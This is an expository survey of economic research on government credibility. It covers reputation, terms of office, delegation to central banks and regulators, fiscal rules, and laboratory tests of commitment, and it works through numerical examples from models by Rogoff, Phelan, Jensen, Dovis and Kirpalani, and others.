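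In *Credible public policy*, Stokey (1991) also uses the threat of moving to a bad equilibrium to give a government a reason to behave well. More recent methods compute the whole set directly. QuantEcon's online lecture *Credible Government Policies* does this for a model of inflation and unemployment by tracking one number, the future value the government can expect if it follows the plan. One number is enough because people in that model forecast only the current period's inflation. If households' demand for money also depends on later periods, the calculation needs a second number.

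These methods can identify promises that people could not believe, but not whether people will believe the others. A government that wants a particular outcome also needs to know how to bring it about. Bassetto (2005) observed that economists had studied this question much less than the features of the best policy, and asked whether a government could adopt strategies that make its preferred outcome the only equilibrium.

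### Earning trust whatever the public believes

Xandri (2012), in *Credible Reforms*, looks for how a policymaker could act to win the public's trust under any reasonable beliefs the public might hold. After a reform, such as the appointment of a new central banker, the policymaker wants what the public wants. But the public does not know whether the reform worked or whether it still faces the old type, who is tempted to break promises.

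In each period, the policymaker first chooses the cost it will bear if it takes an emergency action, such as seizing capital or devaluing the currency. The public then decides whether to trust the policymaker. Finally, both sides see how useful the emergency action would be, and the policymaker decides whether to take it. A high cost reassures the public but discourages the action even when it would do good.

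If the game is played only once, both types choose the same cost in every equilibrium, because the old type would copy any lower cost that won trust. But a range of costs is possible. The lowest is just enough to win the trust of a public that holds the assumed belief about the reform, and the highest would convince even a public that was sure the reform had failed. Economists would usually pick the lowest, since it is best for the policymaker. Xandri objects that it fails if the public is even slightly more sceptical than assumed, or draws an unfavourable conclusion from a cost it did not expect.

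Xandri therefore requires the policymaker to win trust under every belief that is consistent with both sides being rational and knowing this about each other. The result depends on what people infer from an unexpected choice. If it can convince them that the policymaker is irrational, the only safe course is to give up the emergency action completely and permanently. Xandri's main results use the stronger assumption that people keep treating the policymaker as rational as long as some rational plan could explain what they have seen. In a single period, the policymaker must then choose the highest cost in the range.

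Over many periods, the policymaker can gain more freedom by visibly giving up immediate benefits. Suppose the emergency action would have been worth 25 to the old type, but the policymaker took the normal action, worth 10. A rational old-type policymaker would give up that 15 only if it expected to gain at least 15 later. If it could never gain more than 10 later, the public can conclude that the policymaker is not the old type. A reformed policymaker might have given up only 2, so the same choice makes sense for that type.

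A sacrifice this large settles the question permanently, so the policymaker no longer has to accept any cost for emergency action. A medium-sized sacrifice lowers the necessary cost only in the next period. After a small one, the cost returns to its starting level. The effects of successive sacrifices do not accumulate, because an old-type policymaker might have made the earlier ones hoping for a reward in circumstances that never arose. Xandri calls this an element of paranoia. Gains in reputation would be permanent if the public believed that an old-type policymaker who had once held out for a large reward would never settle for a smaller one.

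As in Barro's model, the public learns nothing from good behaviour if the old type would have behaved the same way. The reformed policymaker should therefore hold back when it is only moderately tempted to act but the old type would be strongly tempted. Sometimes this means not acting even when the public and both types of policymaker would prefer action at that moment. *Credible Reforms* (Lannister 2016, Xandri's revision of the paper under a joke name) gives the example of a bank regulator who wants to look tough. The regulator waits until a fairly large bank is about to fail and lets it collapse, even if a rescue would be better. If the bank is large enough, even a tough regulator rescues it and loses the reputation gained so far.

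How long it takes to convince the public depends on how often occasions for a decisive sacrifice arise. If the chance of such a sacrifice is always at least m per period, the chance that the public is convinced within t periods is more than 1 − (1 − m)ᵗ. For m = 0.1, that is at least 65 percent after ten periods and 90 percent after 22. Xandri finds a minimum chance that holds however patient the policymaker is, so a very patient policymaker loses almost nothing by having to prove itself. With m = 0.1, his formula implies a loss of at most about 9 percent of the value of full trust at a discount factor of 0.99, and at most about 53 percent at 0.9.

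These results assume that the public considers only two types. If people can imagine enough other types, the sacrifice will always be consistent with one of them, and no conduct can prove that the reform worked. If they consider only a few, the policymaker can rule them out one at a time. Xandri's policymaker also doesn't start by relying on reputation alone. It first accepts a cost high enough to satisfy people who think the reform failed, and gains discretion only after giving up something that the old type would have kept.

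## Terms of office, successors and who holds a reputation

Earning trust takes time, and an officeholder who makes sacrifices to earn it may leave before it brings any benefit. A policymaker who inflates just before leaving also passes the loss of trust on to a successor. Reputation therefore restrains officeholders only if they care about what happens after they leave, or if somebody who does care can influence them.

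In the earlier Barro–Gordon example, the chance of leaving office acted like a higher discount rate, and the lowest inflation rate a policymaker could credibly promise was 1.7 percent if the average stay was four years. On the same assumptions, the lowest credible rate would be 0.6 percent for an average stay of fourteen years and 3.6 percent for two years. In Barro's 1986 model, an uncommitted policymaker with more than a 47 percent chance of leaving each year would inflate from the start, because the effective discount rate would exceed 100 percent.

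The effect is similar for public debt. In a model by Alesina and Tabellini, a government borrows more when it is less likely to win re-election and when its rivals' priorities differ more from its own. It can spend the money on its own priorities now, and a successor with different ones may have to repay the debt.

### Restraint before a known departure

A policymaker can sometimes show restraint in earlier years even when the last year is known in advance. In an example by Rogoff, the last year could turn out either badly or very badly. The policymaker wants output above its normal level, and within a certain range of inflation rates, further inflation does no extra harm.

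Suppose the policymaker's loss is (π − πe − 10)²/2 for missing the output target, plus π²/2 for inflation up to 20 percent. The loss from inflation stays constant between 20 and 30 percent, then grows again as slowly as it did from zero. If people expect 10 percent inflation, the policymaker's best choice is 10, with a total loss of 100. If they expect 40 percent, the best choice is 40, with a total loss of 300. Holding inflation to 10 percent would then cause a recession deep enough to raise the total loss to 850. Either expectation therefore comes true if everyone holds it.

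People can then expect 10 percent inflation in the last year if the policymaker kept a zero-inflation promise the year before, and 40 percent otherwise. Breaking the promise would raise the policymaker's payoff by 25 that year and lower it by 200 the next. Zero inflation is therefore credible in the next-to-last year for any discount factor of at least 1/8. However, every rate between zero and 10 percent is also possible in that year, so people still have to coordinate on zero inflation.

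The effect is similar if the policymaker cares slightly about what happens after leaving office. The earlier example of a four-year term gave the first year after departure a twentieth of the usual weight, but a much smaller weight is enough. The table shows the lowest credible inflation rate when discretion would give 10 percent, the discount factor between years in office is 0.95, and people hold a breach in the final year of a term against the successor.

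| Years left, including this one | Weight of 1/20 on the year after leaving | Weight of 1/1,000 | Weight of 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A promise just below 10 percent creates almost no temptation to break it, so even a tiny future loss can enforce it. The prospect of keeping that promise gives the policymaker a little more to lose in the year before, and this effect grows quickly with each earlier year.

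There is also some evidence against treating the last term as the most dangerous one. Backus and Driffill noted that inflation in their model tends to be higher near the end of a term, which resembles a political business cycle. Rogoff objected that politicians distort policy most before running for re-election, not in their final term. The hope of staying in office can therefore tempt politicians to distort policy as well as discourage them from doing so.

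### What a successor inherits

These results require people to carry their distrust from one policymaker to the next. They would have no reason to do so if governments picked policymakers at random from a large pool whose make-up everyone knew. Rogoff thought it more plausible that governments choose them less randomly. In that case, if the latest chairman of the Federal Reserve turned out to be uncommitted, people should be more doubtful about the next one.

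Suppose people think it equally likely that the appointment process picks committed chairmen 60 percent of the time or 20 percent of the time. They initially put the chance that any given chairman is committed at 40 percent. If the first chairman breaks the promise, their estimate for the second falls to 33 percent. If the first proves to be committed, it rises to 50 percent. A chairman who cares about citizens' welfare should therefore consider the effect on later chairmen, even in the last year of the term.

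Rogoff conceded that some policymakers may care only about the revenue they can raise by printing money while in power. But he pointed out that such policymakers rarely have fixed, single terms, and that how long they stay in office probably depends on events.

### Two parties that expect each other back

Political parties outlast their leaders, and two parties that alternate in power can restrain each other. In *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-party System as a Repeated Game*, Alesina (1987) studied parties with different aims for inflation and unemployment. Wage-setters sign contracts before an election whose result they can't predict, so they expect an average of the two parties' policies.

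Suppose one party would choose 8 percent inflation and the other 2 percent, and each is equally likely to win. Wage-setters therefore expect 5 percent. If the high-inflation party wins, inflation is 3 points above what they expected and the economy booms. If the low-inflation party wins, there is a recession, because contracts allowed for the other result. Later in the term, new contracts reflect the winner's policy and the effect disappears.

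Both parties might prefer a common policy of 5 percent to these swings, but whoever wins an election is tempted to abandon it. The threat that the other party will then follow its own preferences when it returns to power can deter the winner. Rogoff notes that if both parties are patient enough, this threat can eliminate the swings in inflation after elections.

In a simplified version, each party's loss in a term is the square of the gap between actual inflation and its preferred rate. Under the common policy, each party loses 9 a term. A winner who breaks the agreement avoids that loss in the current term. After that, each party loses nothing in the terms it wins and 36 in the terms it doesn't, an average of 18. If the breakdown is permanent, the agreement holds as long as the discount factor from one term to the next is at least 0.5.

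The agreement lasts only if the rival is likely enough to return to office. If the rival had less than a one-in-four chance of winning each election, the stronger party would expect to lose less than 9 a term without the agreement, and would have no reason to keep it. The parties might still agree on a policy closer to the stronger party's preference.

Such an agreement can make inflation steadier without lowering it. In the example, inflation averages 5 percent with or without the agreement. The parties are keeping a promise to each other, but to remove the inflation bias they would also have to agree on a lower rate.

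American data suggest that the parties did not fully cooperate in this way. Alesina (1988), in *Macroeconomics and Politics*, compared nine administrations from Truman's to Reagan's first. In the first half of the term, output grew by an average of 4.8 percent a year under Democrats and 1.0 percent under Republicans. In the second half, the averages were 4.1 and 3.7 percent. The model predicts this pattern when each party follows its own preferences. However, nine administrations is a small sample, and wars and oil shocks also affected growth.

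### Politicians who retire from a lasting party

In Alesina's model, parties live forever, but the president who makes the decision does not. *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition* (Alesina and Spear, 1987) instead treats a party as a succession of politicians, each of whom can serve one term as vice-president and then one as president. The vice-president wants the president to follow a moderate policy, because that would help the vice-president win the next election. But the president has no further election to win and follows their own preference. Voters foresee this, so they ignore moderate promises even if the candidates care mostly about winning.

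The party can solve the problem if its younger members compensate the president for moderation. With the loss function above, a president who prefers 8 percent inflation but delivers 6 would need compensation worth 4. This could be campaign work, other services, or support in retirement. The vice-president provides it, hoping to receive the same from the next vice-president. The arrangement resembles money, which people accept because they expect others to accept it later. It collapses if a vice-president doubts that successors will provide compensation in turn.

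Even when it works, the two parties' policies generally move only part of the way towards each other, however patient the parties are. By contrast, two parties that live forever would adopt identical policies to protect themselves against losing elections. Compensation weakens this motive because it leaves the winning president as well off as under their own preferred policy. Alesina and Spear suggest that politicians who care how history will judge them might behave more like a party that lives forever.

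### A name as an asset

In business, each generation of owners can have a direct financial reason to protect a firm's reputation. Kreps's *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (presented in 1984 and published in English in 1990) separated a firm's lasting name from the people who trade under it. In his model, a seller buys the name, uses it for one period and then sells it. The next seller pays the same price for it unless the current seller has cheated customers, in which case the name is worthless.

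Suppose a seller earns 10 by dealing honestly and 15 by cheating, and values each unit of money from selling the name next period at 0.9 today. The seller will be honest if the name sells for at least 5.6. Nobody would pay more than 100 for it, but any price in between can last if each buyer expects the next one to pay it. A seller who trades for only one period can therefore have as much reason to be honest as one who stays for many. As in the Barro–Gordon model, though, this depends on a shared expectation, because the seller has no such reason to be honest if everyone expects the name to be worthless.

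In *A Retrospective*, a review of Kreps's work on organisations, Itoh (2016) emphasises that the reputation belongs to the firm and not to any individual. He also describes a difficulty missing from the simple example. No employment contract can cover every situation, so employees have to trust their employer to decide fairly when something unexpected happens. They can't punish unfairness unless they share an idea of what is fair. Kreps thought a firm's culture could provide that shared idea through general principles that managers apply and teach to others.

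A principle that central bankers had followed for years could likewise help people tell real emergencies from excuses.

A departing governor can't sell the central bank's name, so the bank needs another way to make the governor care about its future. Colleagues who are staying have a reason to protect the bank's reputation, and might reward or criticise the governor for how he or she treats it. If committee members leave at different times, there is also no year that is the last for all of them.

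### When the people behind a name may have changed

An institution's record is less informative if the institution can change character without outsiders noticing, as when a developer replaces the AI model behind a familiar product. Barro acknowledged that the difference between committed and uncommitted policymakers might not be permanent. Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, analysed the case in which it is temporary.

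In each period of Phelan's model, households decide whether to produce, and then the government taxes them. A trustworthy government always charges a moderate tax, while an opportunistic one can charge the same tax or confiscate everything. Before each period, there is a small chance that one type of government will replace the other, and households can't see this happen.

Confiscation proves that the government was opportunistic, but a trustworthy one may have replaced it since. Unlike a burst of inflation in Barro's model, confiscation therefore doesn't permanently reduce people's trust to zero. Their trust can also never be complete, because an opportunistic government may have replaced a trustworthy one since they last saw the government act.

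An opportunistic government can't confiscate every time in equilibrium. If people expected it to, one period of restraint would make them almost certain that the government was trustworthy, and the government would give up little by showing restraint, since few people would be producing anything to confiscate. But it can't always show restraint either, because people would trust it regardless of its record, and it would lose nothing by confiscating. After a betrayal, it therefore for a time chooses at random whether to confiscate, and trust recovers gradually.

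For example, suppose households produce goods worth 10 at a cost of 4, and the moderate tax is 20 percent. They are willing to produce if the chance of confiscation is at most one half. Each period, an opportunistic government has a 3 percent chance of being replaced by a trustworthy one, and a trustworthy government has a 5 percent chance of being replaced by an opportunistic one. With a discount factor of 0.95, Phelan's equations give the following recovery.

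| Periods of restraint since the last confiscation | Belief that the government is trustworthy | Share of households producing | Chance of confiscation this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 26% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 49% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 68% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 85% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 100% | 28% |
| 5 or more | 0.95 | 100% | 5% |

After four periods of restraint, every household produces again. If the government is opportunistic, it then confiscates for certain, because further restraint could not raise production. A government with a long clean record is much less likely to betray people than one that has done so recently, but a 5 percent risk always remains. If an opportunistic government had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being replaced by a trustworthy one, full production would take nine periods to return.

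Phelan's result holds however small the chances of a hidden change are, provided they aren't zero. If types were permanent and there was some chance that the government was trustworthy, a patient opportunistic government would never confiscate. The result assumes that behaviour depends only on people's current belief about the government's type. Without that assumption, Phelan describes another equilibrium in which households produce nothing for several periods after a betrayal and then trust the government fully. A patient enough opportunistic government would not betray them again. His model also leaves out falls in trust that come before any betrayal, which he suggests may happen when people see a fiscal crisis coming.

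Continuity of staff and purpose raises the limit on how much people can trust an institution. If the chance of a hidden turn for the worse fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, people's belief could reach 0.99. But continuity also makes a betrayal harder to repair, because people have less reason to think the institution has changed since. A visible change of leadership might then help to restore trust.

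Reputation therefore works best for a lasting body whose members serve long, overlapping terms, care about its reputation and keep the same purpose when governments change. If a government could replace the members or change the purpose at will, people would be less sure that the body's past conduct was a guide to its future conduct. Long terms, protection from dismissal and stable objectives help sustain the body's reputation, and Romelli also counts them towards a central bank's legal independence. A country that relies on such a body's reputation has already partly delegated policy, even if no law requires the body to keep inflation low.

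## How reputation compares and combines with delegation

An insulated body such as a central bank depends on both law and trust. To see what the law can do alone, suppose first that people ignore the policymaker's record and expect whatever the person in charge would choose this year.

### Appointing someone who dislikes inflation more

In 1985 Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who puts more weight on keeping inflation low than society does. Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* describes how this would work. Once firms and workers have set wages, the legislature wants more inflation and complains that the banker keeps interest rates too high. It reappoints the banker anyway, because people expect lower inflation when they know this banker will be in charge next year.

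But such a banker responds too weakly to shocks. In the earlier example, a point of surprise inflation was worth 8 in calm years and 18 in emergencies, which came one year in five. The table shows what different bankers would do in that economy. Negative costs are gains.

| Who sets inflation | Calm years | Emergencies | Expected inflation | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with society's preferences | 8 | 18 | 10 | 42 |
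| A banker who weighs inflation twice as heavily | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6.5 |
| A banker who weighs it 7.25 times as heavily | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | −1.1 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same banker, if overruling costs the government 50 | 0 | 8 | 1.6 | −6.4 |

The best weight society can choose here is 7.25. Expected inflation falls from 10 percent to 1.4 percent, but surprise inflation in an emergency also shrinks, from 8 points to about 1. A banker who cared only about inflation would allow no surprise inflation at all. Rogoff's example is a country that needs to reduce the real value of its debt to prepare for a war, but whose central bank refuses to help.

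The last row shows that a government can do better by keeping a costly power to overrule the banker. In an emergency, overruling a banker who held inflation at zero would gain the government 162, more than the cost of 50. A banker who wants to avoid this raises inflation to 8 percent, where overruling would gain exactly 50. In calm years overruling would gain only 32, less than the cost, so the banker can keep prices stable. A higher cost would let the banker ignore more of the emergency, and a lower one would force the banker to allow too much inflation.

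### Governments that cannot bind their successors

Rogoff's proposal deals with a government's temptation to break its own promise. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, is more concerned with the next government. Elected politicians hold power for a limited time, and a legislature can't bind its successor, so a new majority can reverse any policy. Politicians also have little reason to adopt policies that will succeed only after the next election.

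Majone thinks politicians now delegate so much mainly because they need other people to believe their promises. Older explanations held that politicians lacked expertise or wanted to avoid blame, but Majone points out that they write very detailed tax laws and can hire experts.

Public utilities are prone to time inconsistency because a company can't move its water pipes or power stations once it has built them. Politicians can then please voters by holding prices below the full cost of the service, and investors who foresee this won't build enough. American cities regulated their own utilities throughout the nineteenth century, but between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states set up commissions to do it instead. According to some historians Majone cites, the purpose was to stop cities from imposing rules that would discourage investment.

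Majone adds that a government can sometimes use force at home to make up for a lack of credibility, but it can't do this abroad. If several European countries agree to fine industrial polluters, each is tempted to be lenient with its own firms, and the others can't easily check. Having the European Commission supervise the agreement makes it more credible.

Delegation has drawbacks of its own. Officials may not share the aims of the politicians who appoint them, and voters can't remove these officials. To address the second problem, Majone proposes making independent bodies more accountable without reducing their independence.

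### What reputation can do without a new authority

A government that relies on reputation keeps the decision for itself, so voters can still remove the people who make it. It also doesn't need a legislature that can make binding commitments. Rogoff saw this as reputation's great attraction, since it could work under many different legal systems.

Reputation may also work better for unforeseen events. Rogoff notes that economists in 1960 would have known much less about how to respond to an oil shock than they did by the 1980s. If people judge each response after the event, nobody has to list emergencies in advance.

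In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum (1995) rejected the idea that a policymaker must give up flexibility to keep average inflation low. The average rate of inflation and the response to shocks are separate choices, as in the ideal rule for calm years and emergencies.

Reputation can almost enforce that rule. With one year of punishment and a discount factor of 0.9, the best enforceable rule has an average cost of −7.9, which is better than any banker in the table achieves. Delegation does better when the government is less patient. Reputation beats the best banker whom nobody can overrule only if q is above about 0.46, and the banker in the last row only if q is above about 0.70.

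This comparison favours reputation, however, because it assumes that people can recognise a real emergency and that they settle on the best equilibrium. Delegating to a banker who dislikes inflation requires neither, only that the public knows the banker's preferences.

Many political scientists see a similar trade-off in the number of veto players, the people or bodies who must consent to a change of policy. They argue that a country with more veto players can sustain its policies but has trouble adapting them. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* (2010) uses repeated games to dispute this, and argues that some countries may be both more credible and more adaptable than others.

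### Does delegation only move the problem?

McCallum also objected to delegation itself. If a government can't commit to low inflation, it is hard to see how it could commit to leaving the central bank alone. In his view, contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the motive for breaking promises.

In *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, Jensen (1997) analyzed what happens when a government can change its arrangement with the central bank at a cost. At the start of each year, the government announces a penalty on the banker for inflation. After people set wages, the government can change the penalty at a cost that rises with the square of the change. The banker then sets inflation. A large enough penalty would make the banker choose zero inflation, but once wages are fixed, the government is tempted to reduce the penalty.

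Suppose one percentage point of surprise inflation raises output by 1 percent, and the government wants output 10 percent above normal. It cares as much about missing that target as it does about inflation. If it breaks a promise of zero inflation, people distrust it for one year. The table applies Jensen's formulas to this case.

| Weight on the cost of changing the penalty | Inflation without trust (percent) | Gain from breaking the promise | Loss the year after | Lowest q that sustains zero inflation |
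|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 33.3 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 16.7 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.38 | 2.44 | 0.98 |

Protecting the banker helps a government that nobody trusts, because it lowers inflation from 10 percent to 5, 2 or less. But it also makes the ideal promise harder to keep. If changing the penalty caused no loss, a government with a discount factor of 0.6 could sustain zero inflation through reputation, but not with a weight of 0.25. People would then expect only 5 percent inflation after a breach, so losing their trust would do less harm. Jensen concluded that delegation at best leaves the credibility of the ideal policy unchanged, and only if changing the arrangement causes no loss.

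One reply is that delegation doesn't have to last forever. Rotondi (2000) reports that Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini argued that the arrangement only has to be hard to change for as long as existing wage contracts last. Legislatures usually take time to change a law because they hold hearings and debates first. The notice and hearing that the Supreme Court required in Lisa Cook's case could cause a similar delay. If people can adjust their wages before the government takes control of the central bank, the resulting inflation won't surprise them.

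Rogoff took seriously the view that a central bank is a "mere veil" which the government would remove as soon as the two disagreed. Legislative delay protects the bank only if some group that would lose from surprise inflation, such as creditors, has enough influence to slow the vote. If every legislator wanted more inflation, none would use the right to hold up the vote.

In another reply, Driffill and Rotondi argue in *Delegation of Monetary Policy* that delegation allows more economies to sustain zero inflation. Their *Appendix to 'Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation'* describes a government that announces a harsher penalty than it will apply. In the table row with a weight of 1, a penalty of 10 is enough for zero inflation. Suppose the government announces 12 and applies 10. It loses 4 every year because of the difference. Each further reduction in the penalty would add a larger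 loss than the one before, so the gain from a surprise falls from 16.7 to 6. The loss of trust would still lead to a loss of 16 the following year, so a q of 0.38 is now enough.

That is lower than the 0.50 needed without delegation. But the government has to announce a penalty that everyone knows it won't fully apply, and people have to treat that as keeping its word.

Rotondi's own reply gives the central banker a reputation to protect. A penalty close to the ideal one leaves the banker little to gain from inflation, so fear of losing trust can be enough to prevent it. If the banker would keep inflation at zero even after the government reduced the penalty, the government would bear the cost of changing it without getting any surprise inflation. The penalty then needs only moderate protection from change. In Rotondi's model, a weight of 0.5 on the cost of changing the penalty always suffices,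 provided the banker is reasonably patient and people believe the banker would resist inflating.

Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, accepted McCallum's premise that a government can protect an institution no better than it can protect a policy. Suppose a government promises to pay a firm for a successful project and puts the promise in a law that costs 10 to pass and 10 to repeal. The firm can rely on any payment up to 10. If the right payment is known in advance, handing the decision to an official adds nothing, as McCallum argued.

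If the project turns out to be worth less than the government expected, though, a fixed payment would encourage the firm to put too much effort into it, while an official could lower the payment. This possibility makes the law more useful, so the government is willing to pay for one that is harder to repeal. Perino assumes that the official, unlike the government, isn't tempted to cheat the firm, which is the main reason for delegating the decision.

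Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, argues that the best form of delegation itself requires commitment, and that any form a government would keep without commitment is less than ideal. This is a good reason to doubt that delegation can fully solve time inconsistency. But delegation that cuts inflation from 10 percent to 2 is still valuable, even if a perfectly binding rule would do better.

### Measuring law and trust on one scale

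Rogoff's 1986 model, in which breaking a law against inflation has a fixed cost, also offers a way to compare law with reputation. In the last period, that cost alone has to match the gain from a surprise. In earlier periods, the loss of trust adds to it, so the condition for keeping a promise is

cost of repeal + enforcement ≥ temptation

In the original Barro–Gordon example, with a = 1 and b = 10, the temptation to break a zero-inflation promise is 50. Suppose everybody knows the cost of repeal, and after a breach both the law and people's trust disappear for a year. The table shows the lowest promised inflation rate that people can believe.

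| Cost of repealing the law | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policymaker with no concern for the future needs a law that carries a penalty of 50 for repeal. The penalty needed falls to 25 with a discount factor of 0.5, and to 5 with a discount factor of 0.9. The law can be weaker if breaking it would also destroy a reputation the policymaker values.

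Here law and reputation add up, whereas in Jensen's model more legal protection weakened reputation. Jensen's banker keeps some protection after the government has cheated, which makes the year of distrust milder. Here the government cheats by repealing the law, which leaves nothing to hold inflation down, so people expect 10 percent inflation the next year.

A government that wants to strengthen its reputation with a law should therefore make the law hard to repeal but let a breach have serious consequences. A breach would then do more harm, so Jensen's arrangement is safer for a country that expects its government to eventually lose people's trust.

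### How strict a rule should be when people doubt it

In the models discussed so far, everyone knows how large the penalty for breaking the rule would be. In *Rules without Commitment*, Dovis and Kirpalani (2019) ask what rule to write when nobody knows whether the policymaker will follow it. As in Barro's 1986 model, reputation is the probability that the policymaker is the committed type. The person who writes the rule doesn't know the type either.

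If there is only one period, the strictest rule is best at any level of reputation. An uncommitted policymaker will ignore any rule, so the choice of rule depends only on what a committed one should do.

If there is a second period, an uncommitted policymaker has a reputation to lose by breaking the rule in the first. Take the same government as in Jensen's example, which wants output 10 percent above normal, and suppose its reputation is 0.1 and its discount factor is 0.2. Under a zero-inflation rule, a committed policymaker would deliver zero inflation and an uncommitted one 9.1 percent, so people would expect 8.2 percent. If the rule instead allows 6.3 percent, even the uncommitted type prefers to follow it and keep its reputation for the next period. People then expect only 6.3 percent, less than under the stricter rule, because they believe the policymaker will follow the lenient one.

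It also leaves people unsure which type of policymaker they face, and this doubt lowers the average loss. Raising reputation from 0 to 0.5 lowers expected inflation in the final period from 10 percent to 3.3 percent, but raising reputation from 0.5 to 1 lowers expected inflation by only another 3.3 points. Learning that the policymaker is uncommitted therefore increases the loss by more than learning that the policymaker is committed reduces it. With reputation at 0.5, the loss in that period is 66.7, compared with an average of 75 if people learn the type beforehand.

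The table compares three rules by their expected loss over both periods. The lenient rule sets the strictest target that both types would follow. In the last column, people can't tell what the policymaker did in the first period.

| Reputation | Strict rule, visible conduct | Lenient rule, visible conduct | Strict rule, hidden conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 109.9 | 87.9 (target 6.3 percent) | 109.1 |
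| 0.5 | 81.7 | 68.9 (target 3.3 percent) | 80.0 |
| 0.95 | 61.8 | 63.0 (target 2.3 percent) | 61.5 |

When reputation is low, people need to see what the policymaker does, because otherwise an uncommitted policymaker would lose nothing by ignoring the rule. When reputation is very high, people already expect the policymaker to follow a strict rule, so relaxing it does more harm than good. But under a strict rule, visible conduct would reveal whether the policymaker is committed. An opaque rule, whose breaches are hard to detect, keeps the benefits of the strict target and leaves people unsure.

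The gain from hiding conduct is small in this example, 0.3 out of 61.8. The case for leniency when reputation is low is much stronger. Dovis and Kirpalani apply this argument to bank rescues, where a promise never to rescue banks would discourage reckless lending if people believed it. After the American rescues of 2008, regulators arguably had a poor reputation for refusing rescues, yet the Dodd–Frank Act imposed very strict limits on them. The model suggests that rules allowing partial rescues would have been better, since regulators might have kept them.

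The advice depends on who chooses the rule and on what people expect. If a committed policymaker picks the rule and is patient enough, it will choose a strict one to prove that it is committed, much like the policymaker in King and Lu's model. With an infinite horizon, a strict rule is also best if people coordinate on the best equilibrium. The uncommitted type then restrains itself for fear of setting off a long period of distrust, even if people have no doubt about its type.

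### Rules that increase borrowing

A strict rule can do harm beyond failing to persuade people. In *Fiscal Rules, Bailouts, and Reputation in Federal Governments* (2018), Dovis and Kirpalani consider a central government that has promised not to rescue indebted regions. Regions that expect a rescue borrow too much. The central government could limit their debt and fine those that exceed the limit, but it may not want to fine a region that is already in trouble.

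The model has three periods. Without a debt limit, an uncommitted central government with a poor reputation refuses to help in the middle period, because refusing does it little harm and keeps regions unsure whether it will rescue them later. With a debt limit, it can still appear committed only by imposing painful fines. It waives them instead, which shows everyone that it is uncommitted.

Regions foresee this and borrow more from the start. They will learn the government's type early enough to borrow against a rescue if one is coming, or change their plans if it isn't. This makes a large early debt less risky than if they found out only in the last period. But when the central government has a good reputation, regions expect the fines and obey the limit.

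Dovis and Kirpalani found a similar pattern in European data, using World Bank governance scores as a stand-in for reputation. Stricter rules for regional and local governments were typically associated with larger deficits in low-scoring countries and smaller deficits in high-scoring ones. They call this evidence suggestive. Governance scores reflect much more than a government's willingness to enforce its rules.

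They see the same problem in the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, which limits annual deficits to 3 percent of national income and public debt to 60 percent. Germany and France broke it in 2003 without penalty. After the rescues of Greece, Ireland and Portugal, European governments agreed to tougher rules, and Spain and Portugal soon broke those without penalty too. In 1997 Brazil's central government took over the debts of 25 of its 27 states, and Brazil later adopted strict limits as well.

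Governments with poor reputations may adopt strict rules because a committed government would want a strict rule to prove itself, and an uncommitted government would copy it to avoid being recognised. Adopting a rule is easy, and people learn which type of government they have only when the government breaks the rule.

### When each remedy helps the other

Delegation and reputation are substitutes when either alone would solve the time inconsistency problem. A patient government whose conduct people can easily check gains little from a central bank it can't overrule, and it may lose some ability to respond to emergencies. An impatient government has more to gain from delegation, because the fear of losing trust does little to restrain it.

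Reputation and delegation complement each other when each is too weak alone and the government would lose both by breaking its commitment. Linking a monetary rule to other commitments, as in Rogoff's example of the exchange rate and the tariff agreement, gives the government more to lose. Rogoff also thought it plausible that reputation ultimately sustains every law, even a constitution, because people expect something worse if they abandon the law. A simple law still helps because people can use it to judge when to withdraw their trust.

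Legal protection and reputation also support each other when policy requires judgement that no law can specify. European drug regulation is an example. From 1975, a company with approval for a medicine in one country could ask regulators in other countries to recognise that approval, but those regulators objected almost routinely. In 1993 the European Union created a common agency. Its scientific committees consist of representatives of the national regulators, who serve renewable three-year terms.

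By central bank standards, these short, renewable terms give committee members weak protection from the governments that appoint them. Yet Majone (2000), in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation*, reports that the committees became more independent after the agency was created. Their members wanted an international reputation for good scientific work, and they could earn it only by resisting pressure from home. Delegation gave them decisions that other scientists could judge them by, and their concern for that judgement protected the decisions from government pressure better than their terms of office did.

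## Laboratory tests of reputation against commitment

The theory of repeated games allows both low and high inflation to last when nothing binds the policymaker, so it can't show how much a country would lose by relying on reputation. In 1986 the economist Robert Lucas suggested settling such questions by putting people in the situation and watching what they do. Economists have since paid hundreds of students to play the policymaker and the public. In most of these experiments, policymakers who couldn't commit did clearly worse than those who could.

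### A monetary game with containers of water

In *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, Duffy and Heinemann (2021) turned Barro and Gordon's model into a game about moving water. Container 1 stood for unemployment and Container 2 for inflation. The instructions didn't use either economic term, because students might dislike raising "unemployment" even when the rules rewarded it. Each group had one policymaker and four forecasters.

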